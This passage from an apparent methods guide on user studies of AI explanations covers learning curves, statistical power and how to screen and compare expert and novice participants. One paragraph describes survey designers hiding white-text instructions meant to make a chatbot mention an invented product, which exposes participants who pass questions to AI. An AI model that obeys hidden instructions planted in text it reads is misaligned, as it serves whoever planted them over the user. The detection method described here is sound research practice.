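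Explanations also helped with the leaves, where Saliency was among the best methods despite being one of the least useful for huskies and wolves. In the third task, the AI often confused kit foxes with red foxes, and no method made a significant difference. Colin and colleagues suspect that attribution maps failed there because they show where the AI is looking but not what it is using. A highlight on snow is enough to show that the background matters, but a highlight on a fox's ear doesn't show whether the shape, size or colour counts. In support of this, they found that maps were less useful when the highlighted regions of the two classes looked more alike. *Sparks of Explainability* likewise concludes that attribution maps can reveal simple biases but are ineffective in complex cases.

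The fox result gives a reason to expect that the maps have a low ceiling, but it doesn't show that they do, because participants had only 15 examples. If a map leaves out what the AI detects in a region, people have to learn that from the AI's answers, and the group without maps can do the same.

### How two curves can end level with different scores

After five examples, people with Saliency maps scored 1.8 points below the group with no explanation and 13.5 points below the people with Integrated Gradients. After 15 examples, both explanation groups scored 73%, about 10 points above the group with no explanation. Someone who read only the Utility scores, 1.06 for Saliency and 1.15 for Integrated Gradients, would conclude that Integrated Gradients was better without knowing that its lead had disappeared.

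Recomputing the scores gives an average ratio over the three tests of 1.06 for Saliency and 1.16 for Integrated Gradients. Almost all of this gap comes from the first test, and Saliency is slightly ahead at the last. Averaging the three tests suits users who will have between 5 and 15 examples, but the first test is nearly irrelevant for an analyst who will see thousands.

(The published 1.15 differs slightly from the average of the ratios. For all three methods in the table, the published figure matches total accuracy over the three tests divided by the total without explanations. A conventional area calculation, which gives the middle test twice the weight of the other two, would give Integrated Gradients 1.14. The differences are tiny here, but a paper that introduces a score should state exactly how to compute it.)

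Dividing by the baseline makes the ratio less sensitive to how hard the pictures in each test are, because harder pictures lower everyone's accuracy. But the ratio can also rise when nobody has learned anything, so a reader needs the accuracies too. Between the second and third tests, accuracy with Grad-CAM fell from 85.7% to 84.1%, while its Utility-K rose from 1.29 to 1.34, because accuracy fell more in the group without explanations.

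Ratios are also hard to compare between tasks. The highest possible ratio is 1.80 when people without an explanation score 56%, but only 1.27 when they score 79%, as they did in the last leaf test. SmoothGrad closed about 32% of the gap between baseline and perfect accuracy on the animals and about 40% on the leaves, even though its ratio was higher on the animals (1.20) than on the leaves (1.13).

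### Three noisy points are not a curve

Each accuracy in the table comes from about 30 people answering 7 questions each, or about 210 answers. If every answer were independent, the standard error would be at least 3 points for accuracies between 50% and 75%. It is larger if some people are better at the task than others. If true accuracy varies between people with a standard deviation of 20 points, the standard error is about 4.6 points.

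The crossing of the Saliency and Integrated Gradients curves is a good illustration but poor evidence. If the answers are independent, the 95% interval for the final difference runs from about −8 to +9 points, so the two methods may not be level. The gap narrowed by 13.6 points between the first and last tests, with an interval from about 1 to 26. That would be weak evidence even for a comparison planned in advance, and this is one of 15 possible pairs of methods, some of which could show a large shift by chance.

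The exponential formula can't be fitted usefully to such data, because it has three unknowns and three points leave none to check the fit. An exponential that passes exactly through Saliency's points has a plausible ceiling of 74% but an impossible starting level of −13%. If Saliency's first and last values were 3 percentage points higher and the middle one 3 lower, they would lie on a straight line, which has no ceiling. The points for Grad-CAM and for the group without explanations rise and then fall, so no rising exponential can pass through them.

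The first test also came after five examples, so nobody measured the starting level. In the husky task, the tests showed no explanations and half the AI's answers were wrong, so people in every group should have scored about 50% before seeing any examples. The groups could differ only in how quickly their scores moved away from 50%. In a study that keeps the explanation on screen during the test, the starting level is a first-exposure score, and it can differ between explanations. Researchers who want to measure it have to test people before they practise.

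A better study would test people at five or six points, mostly early, when accuracy changes fastest. If a pilot study suggests that people get halfway to the ceiling in 20 trials, tests after 0, 10, 20, 40, 80 and 160 trials would cover the curve well. Each test needs new items of similar difficulty and should give no feedback. Asking each person more questions improves precision only up to a point. If the standard deviation between people is 20 points and average accuracy is 70%, a study needs about 160 people answering 7 questions each, or 120 answering 20 each, to get a standard error of 2 points. Even with unlimited questions, it would need 100 people.

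### What an average can hide

Suppose ten people each jump from 50% to 90% accuracy, the first after two trials, the second after four, and so on up to the last after twenty. Their average accuracy rises by 4 points every two trials. A researcher who looked only at the average would conclude that people learn this explanation gradually, although each person learned it in a single step.

People who never learn cause a different problem by pulling down the average. If half the participants reach 90% and the others stay at 50%, the average levels off at 70%. The formula for required practice then implies that nobody will ever reach 80%, although half the participants already have. In the study by Baer and colleagues, the participants who saw fully correct heatmaps split in much the same way, but their average rose smoothly during training.

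Sudden learning is common when the task has a simple rule. Smith and Ell (2015), in *One Giant Leap for Categorizers*, reanalyzed two experiments in which people learned to sort patterns into two categories, for example by the width or tilt of their stripes. They aligned the participants' results at the moment each person began a long run of good performance, then averaged them to produce a backward learning curve. In one experiment, people averaged 55% before that moment and 96% after it, with nearly all of the improvement between one block of six trials and the next.

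Lining up the data in this way can create a jump by itself, because the block just before a good run is by definition not a good one. Smith and Ell checked this with simulated learners whose true accuracy they knew, and found that the artefact was negligible for jumps of this size, but their data contained long runs of good performance. If a study has only 20 two-choice trials and counts five correct answers in a row as learning, about a quarter of the people who guess throughout will meet the criterion by chance and look like sudden learners. A backward curve also leaves out anyone who never meets the criterion, so researchers should report how many people were excluded.

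Learning can be sudden or gradual. In 2004, Gallistel, Fairhurst and Balsam reported that individual animals often went abruptly from untrained to fully trained behaviour, and argued that the gradual curve was a product of averaging. Harris followed their suggestion to fit a curve to each animal, and found that many rats learning to approach a food dispenser started late but then improved fairly gradually. People who study a neural network may also learn some things gradually. Someone can grasp in a moment that a model relies on snow, but will probably learn a hundred smaller patterns in its behaviour one at a time.

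### Modelling individuals

Fitting a separate curve to every participant avoids the averaging problem, but 20 right-or-wrong answers are too few to fit one well. As a compromise, hierarchical models estimate a curve for each person while assuming that the people come from a common population, so the group's results supplement each person's few answers.

For a forced-choice test with chance level g, a researcher could assume that some participants never learn and stay at g. Each of the others stays at g until a personal onset o, and from then on follows

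A(n) = c − (c − g)·exp(−r·(n − o)).

A very high r gives a sudden jump and a low r gives gradual learning, so the researcher doesn't have to decide between them in advance. The fitted model estimates the share of people who learn, when they start and how fast they improve.

*Revisiting Hebb* (Musfeld and Oberauer, 2026) used a similar model to analyse two memory experiments. About 300 people saw the same arrangement of six coloured squares 30 times, mixed in with other arrangements, and about 300 others saw the same sequence of nine consonants 20 times. Average recall rose gradually in both experiments. But according to the model, the people who learned typically began after a delay and then improved much faster than the average suggested. The experiments differed mainly in how many people learned and when they started, and people improved at similar rates once they had started.

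If explanation A has a higher average score than explanation B, it may be because more people catch on to A, they catch on sooner, or they understand it better once they do. A designer would respond differently in each case. A worked example in the tutorial might help people who never catch on, but it won't help if everyone catches on and then stops improving at 75%.

*Neurocomputational modeling of rule abstraction and memorization during probabilistic stimulus-reward learning* also estimates an onset for each person and fixes accuracy at 50% before it. After the onset, the probability of a correct answer is 1/(1 + exp(−b·(n − o))), where b is the person's rate of improvement. This formula always approaches 100%, so it would be a poor choice for an explanation that leaves people stuck at 75%.

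Researchers can report when each person learned without fitting a model to the whole population. One method, which MIT distributes as software, defines the learning trial as the first trial from which one can be 95% certain that the person performs above chance for the rest of the experiment. This is much stricter than requiring five correct answers in a row. But it only identifies when people did better than guessing, and someone who reaches 60% accuracy and stays there also has a learning trial, so final accuracy should be reported with it. With any method, plotting a thin line for each participant behind the average takes little effort and will show the worst cases.

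### What a flat curve shows

In *Regularizing Black-box Models for Improved Interpretability*, Plumb, Perer and colleagues (2019) found no sign that people improved over five rounds. They had developed a way to train models so that simple explanations would describe them more accurately, and tested whether people could use these explanations. Participants had to raise a model's estimate of a house price to a target by changing one item at a time, with an explanation that gave the expected effect of changing each item. They worked with an ordinary model and a specially trained one side by side, and their score was the number of changes they needed.

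The specially trained model was easier to use. The 54 participants in the analysis needed an average of 8.00 changes with it and 11.45 with the ordinary model. The number of changes per round stayed about the same from the first round to the fifth, and Plumb and colleagues concluded that learning effects were not significant.

The researchers designed the study to prevent learning so that they could isolate the effect of the explanations. They limited the task to five rounds so that participants would not discover, for instance, that the explanation for item 7 was usually unreliable. They also replaced the items' names with numbers so that participants could not use what they knew about houses. The flat curve suggests that these precautions worked, but it provides very little evidence about whether an estate agent who used the tool for a month, with the real names on screen, would get better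 at it.

The measure could also have masked some learning. The ordinary model sometimes jumped into the target range unexpectedly, so a participant could finish quickly by luck. Plumb and colleagues also excluded six of the original 60 participants because each had at least one extremely long round. They suspected random clicking, which is plausible, but the exclusion would also have removed anyone who got badly stuck in the first round and then worked out what to do.

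The meaning of a flat learning curve depends on its height. If people score 95% from the first trial, they have little left to learn. If they stay at chance, the explanation may be useless, or they may not have practised long enough to start improving. A flat curve at 65% is harder to interpret. It could reflect a true ceiling, a mixture of people who understood at once and people who never did, or learning that was cancelled out by fatigue. Individual results and a few very easy questions late in the session can help to distinguish these possibilities.

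The researcher should also report how much learning the study could have missed. With 50 people and 20 trials each, the 95% interval for the change from the first ten trials to the last ten extends about 6 points either way, even if everyone improves by the same amount. A study that observed no change could therefore have missed a gain of 6 points in a few minutes, which could become a large gain over a week.

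Learning sometimes shows in participants' behavior rather than their accuracy. *The Impact of Concept Explanations and Interventions on Human-Machine Collaboration* (2025) tested models that first identify concepts a person can name and then use them to reach a decision. Participants could change a concept's value to see how the decision changed. Both experts and lay people made fewer changes as the study went on. The paper interprets this as a sign that they explored the model at first and then had a good enough idea of how it worked.

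Boredom could also produce such a decline. But when the model had identified concepts wrongly, the lay participants kept making about two changes per case throughout. Bored people would probably have stopped correcting these mistakes too, so this flat curve is some evidence that the decline reflects learning.

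## Defining and checking participants' expertise

Participants can differ widely in how much they already know about the subject, the type of model or the explanation method, and researchers usually call those who know more experts and the others novices. Researchers should define these terms before recruiting anyone, because the definition determines where to advertise, whom to turn away and which users the results apply to. If they define them afterwards, they can put each borderline participant in whichever group suits the result, and moving even one person can matter in a study of two dozen.

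*Human-Centered Explainability in Interactive Information Systems* (2025), a review of 121 user studies, found that only 34 reported what participants knew about AI and only 57 reported what they knew about the subject matter.

### Four kinds of expertise

Suppose a hospital wants to test heatmaps for an AI that detects pneumonia in chest X-rays. A radiologist with 20 years' experience has domain expertise, and perhaps only that. The radiologist can see that a highlighted patch is only the shadow of a rib, but may assume that a highlight marks disease when it only marks what influenced the output. An engineer who trains language models has machine-learning expertise and will suspect that the AI relies on some accidental cue, such as a label in the corner of the image, but can't tell a diseased lung from a healthy one. Someone who has used the same heatmap method on animal photographs has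 tool expertise and may know that its maps are too coarse to outline anything small.

A fourth kind of expertise is familiarity with the model under study. A radiographer, who takes the X-rays but doesn't diagnose from them, may have seen this AI's alerts every day for a year. They could know that it raises false alarms on images from the portable scanner, without any training in diagnosis, machine learning or heatmaps. This knowledge may help more than the other three kinds in forward simulation, because the task is to predict this particular model's outputs. Participants also gain this kind of expertise during practice trials.

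### Kinds of knowledge and where people hold them

Suresh, Gomez and colleagues (2021), in *Beyond Expertise and Roles*, object to ranking people from novice to expert because it ignores what those people have learned from experience. They also find job roles too crude, since a doctor and a patient both "consume" a diagnostic model's output but need different explanations.

They describe people by three kinds of knowledge instead. Formal knowledge comes from courses and textbooks. Instrumental knowledge is the ability to apply it, which people learn through demonstration and practice. Personal knowledge comes from a person's own life and is hard to write down. People can hold each kind in three contexts: machine learning, the data domain (the subject matter) and the milieu, which means the setting where people use the AI and the society around it. For the X-ray model, the nine combinations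 might look like this:

| Context | Formal | Instrumental | Personal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Machine learning | The mathematics of training a network | Using standard software to train one | Hunches about which settings work |
| Data domain | How pneumonia affects the lungs | Reading chest X-rays every day | Having had pneumonia |
| Milieu | Research on unequal access to health care | Using other AI systems at work | Knowing how colleagues react when a doctor overrules the computer |

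The grid is most useful for choosing stand-ins. Suresh and colleagues suggest that if doctors are hard to recruit, trainee doctors or medical students could take their place, because they share the doctors' formal knowledge. This is reasonable for a task that needs textbook medicine, but students are poor substitutes when the task depends on having read thousands of X-rays, because they lack that instrumental knowledge.

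Suresh and colleagues showed that the grid could describe the people discussed in 58 papers, but it provides no way to measure how much expertise a person has or to test whether they belong in a given cell. Knowledge of one explanation method falls in the same cell as general skill with machine-learning software, and familiarity with a particular model has no cell. An interpretability study should record knowledge of the explanation method and familiarity with the model separately.

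### Six ways to measure expertise

| Measure | Best use | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Job title | Finding candidates | The same title covers very different work |
| Years of experience | Separating beginners from everyone else | Says little about skill after the first few years |
| Self-rating | Learning how confident people are | People misjudge themselves, and applicants have a reason to exaggerate |
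| Knowledge test | Comparing many people on one scale | A chatbot can answer it, and knowing facts is not the same as having a skill |
| Screening task | Checking a skill that the study needs | A chatbot can often do it too if nobody is watching |
| Live interview | Checking that the knowledge is the person's own | Takes staff time, and interviewers may judge differently |

Research on programmers shows that unchecked claims of expertise can be badly misleading. *Do you really code?* (Danilova, Naiakshina and colleagues, 2021) describes an earlier survey of 129 people who said they could program. Only 33 could work out the output of a few lines of code that printed "hello world" backwards. For the 2021 study, the researchers wrote short screening questions and tested them on workers from Clickworker, an online job platform. Of the workers who claimed programming skill, 42% failed. Some may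 have been honest, since a person who builds spreadsheets might call that programming. One question asked which of several obscure programming languages people had used. All but one of the languages were invented, so anyone who claimed to know several was probably bluffing.

Years of experience are easier to check than skill, but they are a weak guide to it. Danilova and colleagues cite research in which the link between programming experience and skill was strongest in the first year and disappeared after about four. Requiring ten years' experience could therefore make recruitment much harder without finding participants who are more skilled. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) recommends that studies report education, years of experience, role or certificates as well as self-ratings. These facts help readers compare studies, but they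 don't show that a participant can do the task.

Self-ratings of AI knowledge are less accurate. Verí (2026), in *Beyond AI Literacy*, pooled three studies that compared people's ratings of their own AI literacy with their test scores. The correlation was 0.055, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one, with a 95% interval from −0.05 to 0.16. All three studies came from one research programme and used versions of the same questionnaire, so other questionnaires might show a stronger relationship. Zhang, Xiao and colleagues (2026), in *How to Assess AI Literacy*, used different instruments with 288 teachers in Taiwan and also found only a weak relationship. Some teachers rated themselves too high and others too low, so researchers can't correct self-ratings by lowering them all.

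Concrete questions may work better. Danilova and colleagues mention a study of 125 students in which self-reported programming experience correlated with performance. "How many SHAP charts have you made in the past year?" is probably better than "How well do you understand explanation tools?"

### A recruitment that had to start again

Naqvi, Balaji and colleagues (*From Curiosity to Caution*, 2026) set out to compare how expert and novice data scientists use SHAP, a popular method that scores how much each input raised or lowered a model's prediction. They advertised a survey on LinkedIn and in machine-learning forums on Reddit. The survey included a published AI literacy test of 31 multiple-choice questions, on which 400 people scored highly.

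The interviews showed that most of these people lacked the knowledge their scores implied. They were also using generative AI during the study itself. Naqvi and colleagues don't say how the applicants got their high scores, but the most likely explanation is that they used a chatbot, because nobody supervised the test and chatbots can easily answer multiple-choice questions. Other studies have this problem too. *A Penny for Your Prompts* (2026) cites earlier research and anecdotal evidence that between 5% and 35% of survey respondents use AI.

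The survey also included MAILS, a questionnaire on which people rate their own AI literacy. Almost everyone rated themselves highly, so it couldn't separate experts from novices, and the researchers dropped it. In one of the studies Verí pooled, 120 adults took both MAILS and the same 31-question test. The correlation was 0.21, so the self-ratings accounted for only about 4% of the variation in test scores.

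Naqvi and colleagues discarded the first round and recruited again through university newsletters, industry Slack channels, LinkedIn groups and people they trusted. They got 290 responses; 108 people qualified and 23 completed the study, 12 as experts and 11 as novices. They were 21 to 30 years old, with a mean age of 25. The experts had worked in their jobs for an average of 23 months, so the study compared people early in their careers with people who were mostly even earlier in theirs, and it provides little evidence about someone with 15 years in the field.

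The researchers classed participants as experts if they scored at least 67% on the test and as novices if they scored 33% to 66%. They chose the cutoff after looking at the scores, partly to get groups of similar size. They also interviewed each participant about their experience and working methods, and say the interview overrode the score in rare cases. But in their table of participants, the final label contradicts the score for 8 of the 23. Seven novices scored above the cutoff, and one expert scored 45%. The test alone would have produced 18 experts and 5 novices.

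After the first round, the researchers had good reason to trust interviews over test scores. But they then in effect defined expertise by the interview, and the paper gives no rule for judging it. One participant classed as a novice was an engineer with 40 months' experience who tied for the highest test score, 94%. Self-ratings would not have settled such cases, because all 12 experts and 6 of the 11 novices rated their knowledge of machine learning at 5 or 6 out of 7.

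### What the experts and novices did

On a video call, each participant worked with a model that predicted which Titanic passengers survived. They read a SHAP tutorial, explored the data and SHAP charts while thinking aloud, and then answered ten multiple-choice questions about the model and the charts. Novices scored 80.9% on average (standard deviation 16.4) and experts 74.2% (standard deviation 17.3).

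Naqvi and colleagues write that the novices performed better. The gap is 6.7 points, or two-thirds of a question, and its standard error is

√(16.4²/11 + 17.3²/12) ≈ 7.0 points.

A gap of about one standard error is too small to justify ranking either group above the other. The 95% interval runs from an 8-point lead for the experts to a 21-point lead for the novices. A study would need about 100 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a true difference of 6.7 points.

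The gap also depends on who counts as an expert. If the engineer with the 94% test score answered all ten questions correctly, moving them to the expert group would shrink the gap from 6.7 points to 2.8.

The differences in how people worked are more informative. Novices based their understanding on the SHAP charts. They read each one closely, went back to check before answering, and generally accepted what it showed. Experts tended to start with a question about the data. They studied one typical chart, skimmed similar ones, and used SHAP to check ideas they already had. Many ignored it and wrote their own code. Their caution sometimes led to mistakes, as several blamed SHAP for oddities that came from the data or the model, and only two found the real source.

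Part of this contrast may come from how the researchers sorted people. In the interview that confirmed who was an expert, they asked about working methods, then used the answers as evidence of how experts work. Someone who described a purposeful method was probably more likely to end up in the expert group. What people did with the charts is better evidence, because the researchers had already sorted them by then. The researchers also began coding the transcripts without the group labels. But the paper illustrates the experts' behaviour with a remark from someone its table lists as a novice, and once illustrates the novices' behaviour with a remark from a listed expert.

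### Who counts as an expert elsewhere

*DECODE* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026) tested a system for finding faulty AI-written descriptions of features inside a language model. Its three "domain experts" were interpretability researchers with one, one and a half, and three years of experience. The domain here is interpretability itself, whereas in a hospital study "domain experts" would mean radiologists. All three knew about the kind of feature involved, but one had never used a tool for exploring features. Participants had a 10-minute interview to establish what each of them knew and a 30-minute tutorial on the categories and the interface.

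They then sorted features into five categories, such as well explained or too noisy to explain. Pairs of experts agreed moderately well on the features that more than one of them had labelled by hand, with a kappa between 0.48 and 0.66 (0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect). Three people are too few to tell whether the disagreements came from differences in experience or from hard cases. Kim and colleagues say that the system has not been tested with less experienced users.

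Lage, Ross and colleagues (2018), in *Human-in-the-Loop Interpretability Prior*, had hoped to use ordinary crowd workers. Their program searched for models that people could follow quickly, which required timing people at every step. In a Mechanical Turk pilot, 33 people averaged 31.6 seconds per question with one decision tree, and 24 people averaged 30.9 seconds with another that had longer paths. The 0.7-second difference had a standard error of almost 4 seconds. The researchers estimated that a full run with groups of this size would cost around $1,000.

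After a pilot with workers, Lage and colleagues ran the full experiment with machine-learning graduate students and postdocs, seven for a model about incomes and nine for one about mushrooms. Response times varied much less, but expertise may not be the reason. The same students and postdocs tested every model in a run, whereas each model in the pilot had a different group of workers. Following a decision tree also requires no knowledge of how it was trained. These participants may have been useful mainly because they were patient and available for repeated sessions. Lage and colleagues recommend testing the people who will use the model, and it is not clear that graduate students would use a mushroom classifier.

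Medical studies of explainable AI often specify participants' medical expertise but not their knowledge of machine learning. *A Systematic Review of User-Centred Evaluation of Explainable AI in Healthcare* (Donoso-Guzmán, Kacafírková and colleagues, 2025) classified the participants in 82 studies using the categories of Suresh and colleagues. Of 116 participant groups, only 9 had knowledge of both the medical domain and machine learning, and for most groups the studies didn't specify any level of machine-learning knowledge. Some papers described a participant only as a "medical expert", which could mean a recent graduate or a senior specialist.

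### A recruitment procedure

1. Write down the minimum and maximum for each of the four kinds of expertise, in terms that someone can check. For example: "reads at least 50 chest X-rays a week, and has never seen this model's output".
2. Advertise where suitable people already work or meet, and leave the exact criteria out of the advertisement so that applicants can't copy them. Use several routes, because personal recommendations tend to bring in similar people.
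3. Ask about specific experience in a short survey, and include an invented tool among the options. *What People See (and Miss) About Generative AI Risks* (2026) used a non-existent AI product called Nexis in this way.
4. Hold a ten-minute video call in which the applicant shares their screen, does a small task and explains each step. Score the call against a written rule, and have a second person score some of the recordings.
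5. Try the survey and the call on a few people whose expertise is beyond doubt, and on a few who certainly have none.
6. Assign everyone to a group before the main test. Publish each participant's background and every case in which a judgement overrode a score, as the table in Naqvi and colleagues' paper allows readers to do.

Researchers can't interview all the participants in an online study with hundreds of people, but they can interview a random sample. Automatic checks help less than they used to. The Nexis study also disabled copying and pasting, and to catch people who gave the questions to a chatbot, it added white text after each open question with an instruction to mention Nexis. But *Recognising, Anticipating, and Mitigating LLM Pollution of Online Behavioural Research* (2025) warns that participants can now hand a whole study to an AI agent that operates the browser and reads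 screenshots, and white text on a white page doesn't show up in a screenshot. Telling participants not to use AI may also give them the idea, according to *Can Crowdsourcing Survive the LLM Era?* (2026), a survey of researchers who collect data from people online.

The clearest sign that recruitment has failed is a person who scored well but can't explain their answers in conversation. Other warning signs are that almost everyone passes the test, almost everyone rates themselves highly, or several applicants claim to have used the invented tool. Written answers can also suggest AI use. Among 44 researchers in the crowdsourcing survey who had noticed AI use, 64% cited an AI-like writing style and 32% cited answers that were very similar across workers. Some people naturally write that way, so these signs justify a call with the applicant rather than automatic rejection.

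Recruitment can also fail without cheating. If known experts fail the screening test, its questions test the wrong thing. If interviews repeatedly show that the test misclassified people, the test isn't measuring what the researchers mean by expertise, and they should rewrite the definition before running the main study.

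## Comparing novices with experts

Suppose a hospital has tested two kinds of explanation on medical students and now wants to buy one for its radiologists. It needs to know whether the kind that worked better for the students would also work better for the radiologists. Whether radiologists would score higher than students overall hardly matters for this decision.

### Does the same method win in both groups?

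To compare novices with experts, researchers should give both groups the same task, explanations and amount of practice, and test at least two explanation methods in each group. The scores below are invented.

| Group | Heatmaps | Example images | Better method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Students | 62% | 70% | Example images, by 8 points |
| Radiologists | 78% | 74% | Heatmaps, by 4 points |

One group does better with heatmaps and the other with example images. A researcher who pooled the two groups in equal numbers would miss this, because the averages would be 70% for heatmaps and 72% for example images, and the choice of method would seem to barely matter. The gap between the methods changes by 12 points from one group to the other, which statisticians call an interaction.

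An interaction doesn't have to reverse the ranking. If radiologists had scored 2 points higher with example images, the gap between the methods would still have shrunk by 6 points, but the hospital could have bought the same product for everyone. The gap can also shrink because the test is too easy. People who score 97% with one method have almost no room to do better with another, so the questions have to be hard enough for the experts.

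Each group also needs its own no-explanation baseline. Radiologists might predict the AI's output correctly 75% of the time without heatmaps and 80% with them, while students go from 55% to 70%. The radiologists score higher with heatmaps, but the students improve three times as much.

*The Impact of Concept Explanations and Interventions on Human-Machine Collaboration* describes one study of doctors and one of lay people, but the two groups did different tasks. Twelve doctors with dermatological expertise diagnosed ten skin images each, and 104 lay people, mostly university staff and students, played 15 games of blackjack. Seven of the 12 doctors changed the concepts that their AI had identified, compared with 23 of the 52 lay people who had the option. The doctors may have intervened more because of their training. But their AI was right about only 70% of the images, whereas the two blackjack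 models were 99% and 81% accurate in testing, so the doctors may have had more to correct. The design suits the researchers' aim of studying concept explanations in two settings, but it can't separate the effect of expertise from that of the task.

Researchers can't randomly assign people to be experts, so experts and novices may differ in other ways even when their tasks are identical. Radiologists, for example, are older than students and may be more patient or better with numbers. In *The Role of Individual User Differences in Interpretable and Explainable Machine Learning*, Gleaves, Schwartz and Broniatowski (2020) had 38 people rate systems that build models automatically. People who did better on tests of numeracy and of resisting a tempting wrong answer found the output easier to make sense of, while subject-matter expertise predicted none of the four kinds of rating. The study used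 ratings rather than tests of understanding, but a five-minute numeracy test is still an easy precaution.

Testing both groups on a second task outside the experts' field is a stronger check. *Explaining Classifications to Non-Experts* (Ford and Keane, 2022) cites work by Searston and Tangen, who found that fingerprint experts beat novices at judging fingerprints but did no better with upside-down faces. If the experts had just been cleverer or more motivated, they should have done better on both tasks.

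### A head start, faster learning or a higher ceiling

An expert can outscore a novice for three reasons, and each has different consequences for an employer. The figures below are calculated from the exponential learning curve, using invented values for the starting level, learning rate and ceiling.

| Participant | Before practice | After 20 trials | After 160 trials |
|---|---|---|---|
| Novice | 55% | 66% | 80% |
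| Expert with a head start | 70% | 75% | 80% |
| Expert who learns three times as fast | 55% | 76% | 80% |
| Expert with a higher ceiling | 55% | 73% | 95% |

A researcher who tested everyone once, after 20 trials, would find that all three experts beat the novice by 7 to 10 points, but could not tell which expert only had a head start, which only learned faster and which had a higher ceiling. The difference matters to an employer, who can train novices to the expert's level in the first two cases but has to hire experts in the third, because no amount of this training will be enough.

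A test before any practice can show whether experts start ahead, and tests early in practice can show whether they learn faster. A difference in learning speed no longer shows after 160 trials. To compare the best performance each group can reach, researchers have to continue until both groups have stopped improving. If they stopped as soon as the experts levelled off, slow novices would look unable to learn.

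The baseline groups should also take all of these tests. A radiologist's advantage over novices may come entirely from knowing what pneumonia looks like, which helps with or without a heatmap.

Nobody appears to have run this full design on explanations of AI models. The grandmasters who studied AlphaZero's concepts learned something in an hour, but no weaker players took the same lesson, so we can't tell from the results whether the grandmasters' expertise helped. The studies below compare average scores or ratings instead of learning curves.

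### How many people a comparison needs

To compare two groups, researchers need roughly

n = 2·(1.96 + 0.84)²·σ²/δ²

people in each, where σ is the standard deviation of people's scores and δ is the smallest difference worth detecting. The constants give an 80% chance of detecting a true difference of that size at the usual 5% significance level. If scores have a standard deviation of 20 points and the researchers care about a difference of 10, the formula gives 63, and a more exact calculation gives 64.

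Few comparisons of experts and novices come close to that. With 12 people per group and the same spread, a study has an 80% chance of detecting a true difference only if it is about 24 points or more. If such a study finds "no significant difference", experts could still be much better than novices, or much worse.

Extra novices can make up for a shortage of experts only to a point. With 40 experts, a study needs 160 novices to match the precision of a study with 64 people in each group. With 32 or fewer experts, no number of novices can achieve that precision.

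An interaction, here a difference between experts and novices in the gap between two methods, is harder to detect than a simple difference between groups. If each person sees only one method, researchers need about 126 people in each of the four combinations of method and expertise, or 504 in all, to detect a 10-point interaction. If each person uses both methods, their general ability largely cancels out, and 64 experts and 64 novices are enough when the correlation between a person's two scores is 0.5. Researchers then have to vary the order of the methods and use new items for each.

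### Matching pictures without knowing about networks

The second experiment by Borowski and colleagues comes closest to the right design. Ten participants knew about convolutional neural networks, such as InceptionV1, and most of these ten also knew about feature visualisation. The other 13 were lay people. Both groups saw the same images, practised in the same way and got feedback after every answer, but the lay people heard a simpler description of the task. Each person answered 160 scored questions, half with photographs as references and half with synthetic images.

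Borowski and colleagues had expected the experts to do better, but found no significant difference (p = 0.44). Both groups did better with photographs, and they found no sign that this advantage depended on expertise (interaction p = 0.53).

This study had only 23 participants, but the standard deviation of their scores was much less than 20 points, so its results are more precise than its size suggests. When participants had nine strongly and nine weakly activating references, they averaged 91% with photographs and 72% with synthetic images, and the published error bars imply standard deviations of about 7 and 10 points. Even with a standard deviation of 10 points, the 95% interval for the difference between the groups would extend about 9 points either way. It is probably narrower, because each person's overall average covers eight times as many questions.

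The comparison of methods is even more precise, because every participant used both methods. A rough calculation from the published test statistics suggests that the advantage of photographs differed between novices and experts by no more than about 7 points. For this task, a researcher choosing between photographs and synthetic images would have made the same choice after testing either group.

Borowski and colleagues also divided the experts into those who knew only about the networks, those who had read about feature visualisation and those who had used it. With synthetic images, accuracy fell with expertise in the first experiment and rose in the second. Some of these subgroups had only one member, so the trends mean very little. Computational neuroscientists, who often study which images excite animals' brain cells, did about as well as machine-learning researchers.

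The task probably explains much of the result. Participants have to notice that one photograph resembles nine others in shape, colour or content, which nearly everyone has practised all their life. Knowing how a convolutional network is trained does little to help someone see that a feature responds to stripes. Borowski and colleagues conclude that future studies may not need selected experts. That is reasonable for studies of this kind, but the result doesn't show that lay people can replace experts when a task involves reading charts or judging diagnoses.

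### Experts and an unfamiliar chart

*Interpretability-by-Design with Accurate Locally Additive Models and Conditional Feature Effects* (2026) includes a small user study of charts. An additive model makes a prediction by adding up one contribution from each input, so a reader can inspect it as a set of curves. An older way to let inputs affect each other is to add heatmaps for pairs of inputs. The new model instead has several curves for an input, each used under a stated condition. For example, one curve shows the effect of the hour on working days and another shows it on days off.

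Twenty-five people answered two questions with each format about a model that predicts bicycle rentals. One question was how long it takes for the passing hours to lower the prediction by 50 rentals. Participants were right 54% of the time with the new curves and 34% with the older charts. Thirteen of them rated themselves as advanced or expert in machine learning, and the published percentages imply these counts:

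| Group | Correct with new curves | Correct with older charts |
|---|---|---|
| 13 advanced or expert participants | 17 of 26 | 8 of 26 |
| 12 other participants | 10 of 24 | 9 of 24 |

The experts did no better than the others with the older charts, although the paper describes heatmaps as standard tools for them. Across all 25 people, accuracy with these charts tended to fall slightly as self-rated expertise rose (correlation −0.29, 95% interval about −0.6 to 0.1, p = 0.14). A strong benefit of expertise would therefore be surprising, but two right-or-wrong questions per person are too crude a measure to rule out a moderate one. Self-ratings of expertise are also unreliable.

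The paper also doesn't discuss a possible interaction in the counts. Almost all of the new format's advantage came from the experts, who got nine more answers right with it, while everyone else got one more. If that pattern is real, the new curves help data scientists but make little difference to beginners. With so few answers, it could easily be chance.

Participants had more practice with the new curves than with the older charts, which complicates both findings. Everyone used the curves first, after instructions and five warm-up questions on a simpler model. They had no such warm-up for the charts. The extra practice may explain some of the new format's advantage. It may also explain why the advantage was larger among experts, if they learned more from the same five questions. Testing participants before and after the warm-up would have helped to show whether experts were better with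 the curves from the start or learned to use them faster.

### When people know the subject

Domain expertise makes a clearer difference when people judge whether the AI is right. Ford and Keane asked 96 native English speakers to judge a neural network's readings of handwritten digits. Half the digits were the familiar 0 to 9, and half were from Kannada, an Indian script the researchers expected participants not to know. With each reading, participants saw the three most relevant examples from the network's training data. They rated how much they agreed that the reading was correct, using a five-point scale.

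Participants recognised 77% of the network's errors when the digits were familiar but only 43% when they were Kannada, even though they had seen a typical image of every digit beforehand. They accepted nearly all the network's correct readings of familiar digits and 90% of those of Kannada digits.

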